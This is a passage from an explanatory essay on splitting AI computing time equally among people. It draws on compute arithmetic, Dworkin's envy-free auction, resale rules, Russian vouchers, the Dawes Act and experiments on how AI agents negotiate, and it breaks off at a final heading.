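A copy is of little use without the chips to run it, and chip time is harder to divide than the earlier example of 100 hours suggested. Each Blackwell chip in Epoch AI's calculation has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least three just to hold Kimi K2.6. A person with 3.6 minutes on a single chip could not run the model.

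Providers serve many people at once so that they don't have to read the whole model separately for each one. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read the model's 500 gigabytes, which it must do for each new token. One reading can serve hundreds of users, and the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users are making ordinary requests. This only saves time if they all use the same model. If each of the 870 used a different one, the rack would have to read a different file for each person, and everyone would get far fewer tokens.

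In practice, a share of computing time would probably be a claim on a service that many people use together, as Altman's tokens are. Holders could use their shares for any purpose, but they would get much more from them if they chose a popular model.

### Why training does not divide

The largest training run that Epoch AI has on record is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, going by the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The number of people who would have to pool a whole year's shares follows from the 16.4 hours of H100 time that each would have:

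5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 139 million chip-hours

139 million chip-hours ÷ 16.4 hours per person = 8.5 million people

That is about the population of New York City, and none of them could use any AI for the rest of the year. Less precise, 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of people. But chips in real use run well below their rated speed, which would raise the number again.

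The final run also takes only part of the computing power needed to develop a model. OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A group that had to run its own experiments in the same proportion would need more than twice as many members. The computing power behind the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and the world's stock of it 2.6-fold, so the number of shares that a leading run requires roughly doubles every year.

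Splitting up the training run would not help, because it would produce several small models, just as ten people with 100 hours each would end up with ten. The small models would not add up to a strong one. They would have learned much the same things from much the same text, so a problem too hard for one would probably be too hard for the others. This is partly why companies keep building larger data centres. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

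Somebody must therefore decide on behalf of millions of people what to train. The members of a pool share one model, with one selection of training text and one set of rules about what it will refuse to do. They can't each settle these questions with their own 16 hours, so they might vote on them or leave them to a company, as nearly everyone does now.

People would still have some choice. The world's population could form about 940 pools of 8.5 million members each, so a person who disliked one pool's plans could join another. There would be far fewer in practice, because people would want to keep most of their shares for running models. A single share might also cover some of the computing needed to adapt a finished model to its holder's purposes, which is much less than training a new one takes. But somebody would have to train that model first, and people who never joined a pool would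 still have to live with the models the pools produced.

### Absolute and relative size

A small share can become more useful without becoming a larger part of the whole. In September 2026, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the previous three years, as Stewart reports. That is about 13-fold a year, somewhat faster than Altman's guess of tenfold. The cost fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, and faster than that of any other transformative technology they compared.

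If that continued, a share that pays for one hour of an agent's work today would pay for 13 hours of equally good work next year and 169 hours the year after. The holder would be much better off in absolute terms, but the work everyone else could get from their computing time would grow at the same rate, so the holder would still have one eight-billionth of the total.

Unlike a fixed fraction, a fixed number of tokens becomes a smaller share as total use grows. According to Altman, more than six years ago OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month. Someone who received that many today would have much better models, but only a millionth of the tokens the heaviest user now has.

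The absolute size of a share matters most for purposes such as learning and health advice. A good answer is just as useful to a student trying to understand fractions, or a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together, if somebody else has a thousand times as many tokens. Falling costs may help such people more than any division of the chips.

The relative size of a share matters when people compete. Suppose two people bid for the same house, and each has an agent that researches the price and plans the offers. If both agents can do 13 times as much work next year, one bidder will still lose. In a lawsuit, a customer with one hour of an agent's time might face an insurer with 100 hours. A year later they would have 13 hours and 1,300, which is the same ratio. Persuasion is similar because people have limited attention, so if everyone sends more messages, no sender gets a larger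 part of it.

Many uses have elements of both. The customer with 13 hours can have every clause of the policy checked and will miss fewer deadlines, which might be enough to win a strong case however much the insurer spends. A student who learns more easily is better off, but may be no closer to a university place if all the other applicants have learned more too.

A chip shortage would affect the two kinds of use differently. Epoch AI thinks demand is probably growing faster than supply, which will raise the price of the most capable models. It expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models while the largest go to work that justifies the price, such as programming. Because efficiency is improving fast, those smaller models should soon match today's best. People with small budgets could then get better medical advice every year but still face stronger models than their own whenever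 they bid, argued or bargained against someone who could pay more.

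## Trading equal shares, and whether equality survives it

An hour of computing time that starts at once is worth much more to someone with a deadline than to someone who can wait until tonight. If everyone gets the same mixture of urgent and overnight hours, many people will want to swap. Whether they are still equal afterward depends on what each of them has to trade with. Dworkin's theory of justice starts from an imagined auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend.

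### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin set out the theory in a 1981 essay on equality of resources. He imagined shipwreck survivors who reach an uninhabited island, rich in natural resources, with no belongings. They want to divide the island fairly and agree that the division must pass what he called the envy test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, a division fails if anyone "would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle". The test ignores feelings, so the division can still pass if a survivor bitterly resents his neighbour, as long as he wouldn't swap bundles with her.

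Dworkin thought the test was too weak on its own. Identical bundles always pass, because nobody can prefer a bundle exactly like their own, but the bundles may suit some people badly. He therefore gave each survivor the same number of tokens and added an auctioneer, who divides the island into lots and proposes a price for each. If two people want a lot at its price, or nobody does, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer.

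The auction prices measure what other people give up when someone takes an item. Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2023), a set of course notes, compares a tiny apartment in Manhattan with a large ranch in Wyoming. The two could be equal shares because so many other people would bid for the apartment. Equality in this sense doesn't require people to own the same things or to be equally satisfied with what they own.

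### Ana and Ben

Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on earlier work on envy-free division by the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, according to the *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian. Their version of the auction is known as competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same budget in an artificial currency, and prices settle where demand equals supply. *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, by Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, illustrates the method with food banks that use such a currency to divide a food donation.

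Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and 100 urgent hours and 100 overnight hours of computing time are for sale. Ana values an urgent hour at 3 and an overnight hour at 1. Ben values an urgent hour at 1 and an overnight hour at 2. If they split everything equally, each gets 50 hours of both kinds:

Ana: 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200

Ben: 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150

In the market, an auctioneer might start by charging half a credit for an urgent hour and one and a half for an overnight hour. Urgent hours are then so cheap that even Ben gets more value per credit from them. He and Ana each try to buy 200, although only 100 exist, and nobody wants the overnight hours. The auctioneer raises one price and lowers the other until both stand at one credit. Ana now spends her 100 credits on the urgent hours and Ben spends his on the overnight hours:

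Ana: 100 × 3 = 300

Ben: 100 × 2 = 200

Ana and Ben are both better off than under the equal split. Neither envies the other, because each would value the other's hours at only 100.

Equal budgets guarantee this absence of envy. Ben's hours cost 100 credits, so Ana could have bought them, but she chose the urgent ones. With any number of buyers, each could have afforded anyone else's bundle but preferred their own.

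The result is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make both people better off. Any set of hours that Ana would prefer to her own costs more than 100 credits at the market prices, since otherwise she would have bought it, and the same is true for Ben. A division that both preferred would therefore cost more than 200 credits, which is impossible because all the hours on sale cost exactly 200.

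Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, studied when a division can be both efficient and free of envy. *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations* (2026) credits him with the first rigorous account of the tension between the two aims. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, give further arguments for the equal-income method when people's values simply add up, as Ana's and Ben's do, including that an increase in supply never hurts anyone. If a supplier adds 100 overnight hours, the price of an overnight hour falls to half a credit. Ben can then buy all 200, which he values at 400, and Ana keeps her 300.

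### What the market assumes

Ana and Ben gain because there are two kinds of hours and they value them differently. If all computing time were alike, a market with equal credits would only reproduce the equal split, however much more one holder could do with the time. *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) gives the example of a single resource that one person values 99 times as highly as another does. With equal budgets, each of them still buys half.

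The hours must also be divisible. Suppose only one task can go to the front of the queue, and Ana and Ben both want that place. At any price up to 100 credits both try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) uses a case like this to show that a market with exactly equal incomes may have no equilibrium. Giving Ana 101 credits would let her outbid Ben, but he would then envy her. A lottery would be fairer, because before the draw neither would prefer the other's chances, though the loser would still envy the winner afterwards.

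Other assumptions concern people outside the trade. The market doesn't account for any harm that Ana's urgent hours do to a third person, and it doesn't supply public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. The credits must also be useless for anything except computing time. If Ben could spend his on rent, he might not buy any.

### An equal currency for every agent

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply Dworkin's auction to AI agents. They expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise, and they want rules in place before such a market develops by accident. They suggest giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency. Each user's agent, which would not itself be for sale, would bid on the user's behalf for shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets, priority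 in the queue and specialised tools.

Ideally, an agent would bid more for what its user wanted more, and high bids might need the user's approval. Agents could also pay each other to give way. In one of the paper's examples, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation, and one yields in return for currency it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. Tomašev and colleagues want the outcome to pass Dworkin's envy test, and they count any leftover currency as part of each person's bundle.

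Equal purchasing power is meant to protect users whose agents are less capable. The researchers admit that it may not, because a better agent may bid more skillfully or get more out of what it wins. They cite early evidence that stronger agents negotiate better deals for their users.

Ana and Ben's market shows how much a clever bidder might gain. Prices depend on what buyers appear to want, and *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) demonstrates that a buyer can profit by feigning other wants. Suppose Ana's agent pretends that she values an urgent hour at 3 and an overnight hour at 5. The market responds by charging 0.75 credits for an urgent hour and 1.25 for an overnight hour. Ana spends 75 credits on all the urgent hours and her other 25 on 20 overnight hours. Ben's 100 credits now buy only 80 overnight hours:

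Ana: 100 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 320

Ben: 80 × 2 = 160

Ana's agent could exaggerate a little more, raising her result to almost 325 and pushing Ben's down almost to 150, which is what he would have had without trading. She would take nearly the whole gain from trading. The division would still pass the envy test despite this unfairness, because Ben would value Ana's bundle slightly less than his own.

Misreporting can at most double what a buyer gets when values add up as Ana's and Ben's do and everyone has a fixed budget, according to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016). A single buyer among millions would also barely move the price. But a company whose agents bid on behalf of millions of users could move it if those agents all shaded their bids in the same way.

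The other limit that Tomašev and colleagues admit is that some people have no agent or don't want one in the market. If Ben never bids, Ana's 100 credits are the only money in the market, and the price falls until she can buy all 200 hours. She gets 400 and he gets nothing, although they started with the same budget. The researchers say such people would need an additional mechanism but don't specify one.

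### Selling the credits for money

Two people who swap urgent hours for overnight ones both still have computing time, but someone who sells their credits for ordinary money gives that time up. Altman's proposals would let people resell their shares. Tomašev and colleagues also consider letting holders exchange agent currency for traditional currency, with regulation and perhaps human oversight.

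Suppose Ana has $1,000 in the bank, while Ben has nothing and owes rent. He sells her his 100 credits for $100. Both prefer the result, but Ana now directs all 200 hours and Ben directs none. Ben would gladly change places with her, but because of her savings, he would have done so before the sale too. The sale turned an existing inequality of money into an inequality of control over AI.

Real buyers differ greatly in income and wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. If anyone could buy credits with dollars, spending power in the credit market would come to resemble spending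 power elsewhere.

People who start with equal wealth would not stay equal, and Dworkin recognised that luck would soon upset his auction's result. If one survivor's crops fail while another's thrive, the first would prefer the second's bundle. His remedy was insurance. He thought that if everyone could have bought cover on the same terms, the losses of people who declined it reflect a choice. In her doctoral dissertation, *Equality of Resources*, Reich (2014) argues that even this is too optimistic, because real prices differ from those of a perfect auction and nobody bidding on the first day can foresee what a resource will turn out to be worth. She concludes that trade would upset equality even among people with the same talents and no handicaps, and relies on compulsory insurance instead of the market to maintain it.

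A fresh allotment of computing time every month would restore equal credits, but not equal wealth. If Ana earns money from her credits in January, she begins February with the same number of credits as Ben and more money to buy his.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried transferable equal shares on a national scale. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, children included, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for a fee of 25 roubles. More than 140 million people collected one. They could use it to bid for shares in state companies, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it for cash. By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, the government had privatised about 15,000 companies.

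The vouchers sold for very little, from roughly $4 in 1993 to roughly $20 near the end of the program. Even at $20, all of them would have cost about $3 billion, in a country with some of the world's largest oil, gas and metal companies. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, and many families needed cash more than a claim on a factory they knew nothing about. Investment funds collected about a third of the vouchers, and many of the funds later paid their investors little or nothing.

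Resale only partly explains why equal vouchers didn't produce equal ownership. Most companies chose a form of privatisation that let their own workers and managers buy 51 percent of the shares on favourable terms, which left a minority for everyone else. Some of the largest fortunes also owed much to a separate scheme that a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented. In 1995 and 1996, after the vouchers had expired, the government borrowed from banks and pledged its stakes in major companies as security, and the banks or their associates then acquired the stakes cheaply. The owners of the bank Menatep got 45 percent of the oil company Yukos this way, for $159 million.

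If computing time were allotted monthly, someone who sold one month's hours would still get the same number the next month. A Russian who sold a voucher in 1993, by contrast, gave up a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasted. The value of an hour is also easier to judge than that of a voucher, since providers publish their token prices. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a year's equal share of current world output, 20 million tokens, would sell for $20.

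These advantages disappear if people can sell future allotments. Someone in debt might sell ten years of computing time for a low lump sum because they needed money urgently and the future value of the hours was very uncertain. Using future allotments as security for a loan could have the same result.

### The Dawes Act

The United States government, by contrast, restricted sales when it divided Native American land. The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, authorised the president to break up reservations that tribes held in common and assign plots to individuals. A head of a family was to get 160 acres, a single adult 80 and most children 40. In 1891 Congress replaced this scale with an equal 80 acres for each person. The government held the plots in trust, normally for 25 years, during which the holders could not sell them.

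Tribal and individual holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres never belonged to an individual. The government either classed this land as surplus after assigning the plots or obtained it from the tribes by other agreements, then opened most of it to settlers. Individuals lost another 27 million acres, about two-thirds of all the land they had received, through sales, debts and unpaid taxes.

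The ban on sales should have protected those 27 million acres for a generation, but it lasted only as long as the government wanted to keep it. In 1906 Congress allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust early for holders he judged competent, and officials later ended it for many people who had not asked. Their land could immediately be taxed and sold, and most of them soon lost it.

The comparison with computing time has limits. The tribes already owned the land, and the act broke up a form of common ownership that many of them wanted to keep. A computing share would be something new, and nobody would lose a home by selling one. Land also doesn't renew each month, as a computing share would, so a family that sold its plot had nothing to fall back on.

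The surplus land is the more worrying parallel. Most of the loss came from what the government left out of the equal division, and no rule about resale could have prevented it. Altman's imagined split also left 60 percent of all tokens to the market. Even if nobody could sell a personal share, rich buyers could buy most of that 60 percent.

### Rules against concentration

Growiec and colleagues recommend a complete ban on trading for a related proposal, universal basic capital, which would give each person a holding that pays part of the income from capital. They write that such holdings "should not be transferable or accumulable", because otherwise they would stop reducing income inequality. They spend only one sentence on this and don't model resale. Presumably, people who need cash would sell to people who have it, and ownership would return to roughly what it was before the holdings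 were distributed.

The argument is strongest for permanent holdings. It is weaker for monthly computing time, because someone who sells one month's allotment still receives the next. But resale becomes a more serious matter if another part of their analysis is right. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, income goes increasingly to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, while the share going to AI software shrinks towards zero. A claim on chip time could then become most valuable just when people have lost their wages and are under the greatest pressure to sell.

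A government could restrict sales without banning them altogether:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | Direct purchase of other people's shares | Holders can't turn spare hours into cash |
| Rental only | Permanent loss of a share | A renter can still direct most of the hours for a time |
| Expiry and renewal | One bad sale costing a lifetime's shares | Holders can't save hours for a large project |
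| A cap on holdings | Any one buyer gathering too much | Large projects need an exemption |

A ban on sale would be hard to enforce. Ben couldn't sell Ana his hours, but he could use them to write the software she wants and sell her that, with the same result for both of them. Stopping this would mean forbidding people to earn a living with their own AI. A ban would therefore work mainly against buyers who need the computing capacity itself, for instance to train a model.

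Rental protects the holder better than it protects everyone else. If Ana rents all her neighbours' hours every month, they still own their shares, but she decides how the hours are used for as long as they need the rent. Contract length is crucial, because a 30-year lease paid in advance is close to a sale. Expiry works better if holders can sell only the current month's hours and courts refuse to enforce promises to sell later months' hours.

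A cap on shareholding would directly limit concentration. If nobody in a world of eight billion people could hold more than 1,000 shares, at least eight million people would have to hold some. OpenAI's heaviest user consumes the equivalent of 60,000 shares, which is 60 times the limit. Training a leading model takes the shares of about 8.5 million people, so any group that wanted to train one would also exceed the limit. The government could exempt groups whose members had all joined voluntarily, but a company could then pay people to join. A company could also evade the cap by buying shares in the names of employees or shell companies, so enforcement would require a reliable register of who actually controls each share.

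Another policy would leave companies free to buy computing capacity and would distribute what they pay among citizens. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has proposed that states sell tradable permits to build robots or computing capacity and distribute the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues point out that such a policy would spread only the proceeds of the capital, which a narrow group would still own.

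### The case for free resale

If a ban stops Ben from selling, he still has to pay his rent. He keeps 100 hours that he values at less than $100, and Ana doesn't get hours she would have paid for. Anyone who defends the ban has to explain why Ben should be worse off for the sake of equality.

People who only ask ordinary questions would also have more computing time than they could use. If they couldn't sell it or give it away, the unused time would stay idle or return to the supplier, which could sell it to someone else and keep the money. A right to give time away would not help holders who need cash.

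The best reply is that a sale can harm people who take no part in it. Democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes, even when buyer and seller both want to, because a person who bought a million votes would gain power over everyone. A sale of computing time usually has no such effect, so nobody else has much reason to object if Ana buys Ben's hours to finish her accounts. But if one buyer collects enough hours to flood an election with tailored messages, even people who kept their own shares will be affected.

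This argument applies to very large holdings and doesn't justify stopping Ben from selling one month's hours. Allowing short-term sales under a cap would address it with less restriction than a total ban, provided the government could trace who was buying. If it couldn't, a ban would be easier to enforce, though it still wouldn't stop people from selling the finished work.

### People who are born later

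An equal division among the living gives nothing to a child born the next day. Russia issued vouchers only for people born by 1 September 1992. Under the Dawes Act, children born after the government had divided their reservation generally had to wait to inherit land, and each death split the plots among more heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract that had 439 owners. The owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The tract earned $1,080 a year in rent and cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer.

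Renewable shares avoid this, because each new allotment can include everyone alive at the time. If Ana and Ben have a daughter, the system can issue 100 credits to her as well, without taking any back from Ana or Ben. There are then 300 credits for the same 200 hours, so the average price rises from 1 credit an hour to 1.5, and 100 credits buy about 67 hours instead of 100.

Worldwide, population growth alone would dilute each share by less than 1 percent a year, since about 130 million people are born annually and a little over 60 million die. Computing capacity, meanwhile, is more than doubling each year.

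Permanent transferable shares would make newcomers much harder to include. Suppose Ana had bought Ben's share permanently. Giving their daughter a share would then mean taking back some of what Ana had paid for, and Ana would have reason to resist or demand compensation. If Ana had bought only the current month's hours, her claim would expire before the next allotment.

Somebody must also direct the shares of small children. If parents do, a couple with four children will control six shares, while a person living alone will control one. The economist John Roemer avoided this problem in his 1994 plan for a socialist economy with markets, which Growiec and colleagues list as a forerunner of universal basic capital. Each citizen would receive an equal number of coupons on reaching adulthood, could exchange them for shares in companies or funds but not for cash, and would return them to the state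 at death. Giving computing time only to adults would likewise keep large families from directing extra shares, but a 15-year-old who wanted an AI tutor would have to use a parent's computing time.

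## Why equal shares have unequal effects from person to person

Two people can receive the same number of hours, keep them all and still get very different results. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring equality by the goods people hold, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk has to spend part of their income on getting about, and may still reach fewer places than a neighbour with the same income. Sen therefore wanted to compare what people are able to do.

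Suppose Ana and Ben each spend ten hours of AI time trying to recover a deposit from a landlord. Ana may succeed where Ben fails because her agent runs on a better model, because she gave it better instructions, or because she kept her receipts and can afford to sue. In Dworkin's terms, they have equal shares but unequal impact. Giving Ben the same model as Ana would not teach him to instruct it, and neither a better model nor better instructions would replace receipts he didn't keep.

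### The quality of the agent

*Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the effect of agent quality in a market for real goods. In December 2025, it recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees to trade their belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, through AI agents for a week. Each employee got $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again.

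The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned how the markets differed and which one was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

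In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was at least a fifth of the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

The participants barely noticed, rating the fairness of Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked the Haiku result higher, a split that chance could easily produce. Krier expects people with a poor agent to switch to a better one, but they can't do that if they don't know their agent is poor. A more reassuring possibility is that participants cared less about a few dollars than about which things they ended up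 with, since they could see what they had bought and sold in all four markets when they ranked them.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and nobody was trying to exploit a weak agent. All the agents were Claude models. The price estimates used only completed deals, so Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Opus's items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its better model is worth paying for.

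An earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), covered more companies' models and more expensive goods. It had nine models bargain with one another over real cars, homes and electronic devices. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers represented by a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers represented by one received 9.5 percent less on average. Weak models also made mistakes that their bargaining position doesn't explain. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

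A buyer might never notice losing 2% on a $30,000 car, or $600. But Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, by analogy with high-frequency stock trading, so small losses could add up.

More recent models still differ in how well they negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a supply chain, and they split the gains very unevenly. A larger model isn't always a better negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that results improved with size among Google's Gemini models but not consistently across all the models it tested. A government that wanted to give everyone a good negotiator would have to test how well models negotiate instead of choosing the largest.

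Equal computing time doesn't ensure equal quality either. The strongest agents use up a share much faster than weaker ones, so a holder without savings has to choose between a good agent and a long-running one. A holder with savings can use the share for one and pay for the other.

### The skill of the user

Project Deal suggests that instructions matter little, but *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found the opposite. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Elsewhere, the seller could get $18,000 and the buyer could buy one for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same information, and everyone had the same goal because their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

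When AI agents bargained for people, results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, and they depended heavily on who had written the agents' instructions. In a presentation of the study, Imas and colleagues attribute about 17 percent of the variation to participants' individual characteristics and report that better models made little difference. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

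The two experiments probably had different results because one gave participants more opportunity to use skill. Anthropic briefly interviewed its employees and turned their answers into instructions. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a whole strategy, which they could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting. A user's skill might therefore matter less with an agent that needs only a short interview.

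Handing the decision to the AI can have a similar effect. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players in a negotiation game could use the same AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own, but players who used it for advice or coaching often changed or ignored its suggestions. Delegation avoided the resulting loss of joint gain, although the evidence that it made individual players better off was only suggestive.

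### What happened when everyone got the same AI

Early workplace studies suggested that AI would narrow gaps in performance between people. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues summarise several of them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). In one, 5,172 customer-support workers got an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled workers resolved 30 to 34 percent more issues an hour, while the most experienced gained little.

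A 2023 trial in Kenya found the opposite. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of 640 small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, as reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The adviser lowered the performance of owners who had been doing badly by nearly 10 percent, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. A trial today might turn out differently, because four in five of the owners had never used generative AI before (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*).

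Trials from 2025 and 2026 are just as divided. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to use several documents to diagnose a business problem and answer a boss's email about it. Without AI, people with more education outscored the rest by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14.

The researchers then took the assistant away and asked questions about the same task. People with less education kept a small part of their gain but trailed the better-educated AI users by 0.20 standard deviations. Someone who runs out of hours halfway through a month would be in a similar position.

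In Sierra Leone, the same AI helped strong students most. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used the company's AI tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks, with two students to a device. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. But the gain was larger by 0.195 for every standard deviation by which a student had started ahead. If the overall figure is right for an average student, these are the gains on either side:

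One standard deviation above average: 0.258 + 0.195 = 0.453

One standard deviation below average: 0.258 − 0.195 = 0.063

Google DeepMind acknowledges this "achievement gap" in its announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). It suspects that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold weaker students back, and doesn't expect more capable AI to solve the problem by itself.

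School results don't always predict who will gain, however. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. Those who used the free version of ChatGPT scored 56 percent on the final test, against 48 percent for those who used other resources but no language models. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, but skill at questioning the model and checking its answers did. It isn't clear how good the measure of that skill was, because the paper lists it among the abilities students rated for themselves, then says the researchers inferred it from behaviour.

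### When AI narrows gaps and when it widens them

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments. Seven found that AI narrowed gaps between workers, and three found that it widened them. The paper explains the difference with a model in which a job consists of several tasks and AI takes over each one once it does it better than the worker.

Suppose a good letter to a landlord takes both drafting and judgement about what to argue, and its quality is the square root of the two skills multiplied together. Ana scores 9 for drafting and 4 for judgement. Ben scores 4 and 1. They then get an AI that can draft but can't judge:

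| AI's drafting skill | Quality of Ana's letter | Quality of Ben's letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

An AI with a drafting score of 9 helps only Ben, because Ana already drafts that well. An AI with a score of 36 helps them both, but Ana gains more because she has better judgement. As AI improves, it can therefore narrow a gap and then widen it. Ana's letter is still only twice as good as Ben's, so the gap grows in absolute terms but not in proportion. If the second AI could also judge as well as Ana, both letters would score 12.

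Ana is better than Ben at both tasks. Benzell and Myers show that the order in which workers benefit can reverse when people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other, so a stronger worker like Ana may benefit first.

This fits the trials reasonably well. In Argentina, the AI could do most of a self-contained writing task. The Kenyan owners had to decide which advice suited their business and then carry it out, and students with a tutor still had to understand fractions themselves. But in the model, people use AI only where it is better than they are, and the Kenyan owners who lost money by following its advice evidently did not know when it was better.

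The effect also depends on who uses the AI. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, usage was 39 percent among the lowest-rated workers and 18 percent among the highest-rated. Weaker workers can catch up partly by using the tool more, if they have enough computing time.

Equal shares should therefore have the most equal effects on jobs that an agent can finish from a short request, and those jobs are becoming more common as models improve. Even then, equal performance may not bring equal incomes. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that the experiments mostly measure how AI helps workers and provide less evidence about AI replacing them. If employers stop paying for letters just as Ben learns to write as well as Ana, he won't earn more from writing them.

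### What else the user has

An agent can't supply rights or evidence that its user lacks. If Ben rented his room without a contract and paid in cash, he may not be able to prove that he paid a deposit, however well his agent writes. If Ana has savings, she can refuse a low offer and wait for a court to decide. She may also know a lawyer who will read her agent's letter for free.

Current agents are poor at using such advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the median price in most results was the same whether the seller had a good alternative and plenty of time or a poor alternative and very little time. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which compared agents with different amounts of information, the better-informed side got the smaller part of the gains with all five models, although economic theory predicts that it will do better.

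A larger budget can even be a handicap. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the best and worst average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Some agents told the seller their limit, and the seller raised the price towards it. But part of the difference is automatic, because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

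Poorer users may not benefit from these weaknesses for long, because developers have good reason to correct them and a rich user can already tell an agent that the budget is smaller than it is.

Even when AI helps everyone in the same proportion, people who start with more gain more. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little evidence that AI changed sales by a different percentage for small online sellers than for large ones. A 10 percent increase adds $100 in sales for a shop that sells $1,000 of goods and $10,000 for one that sells $100,000.

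### Giving everyone the same model

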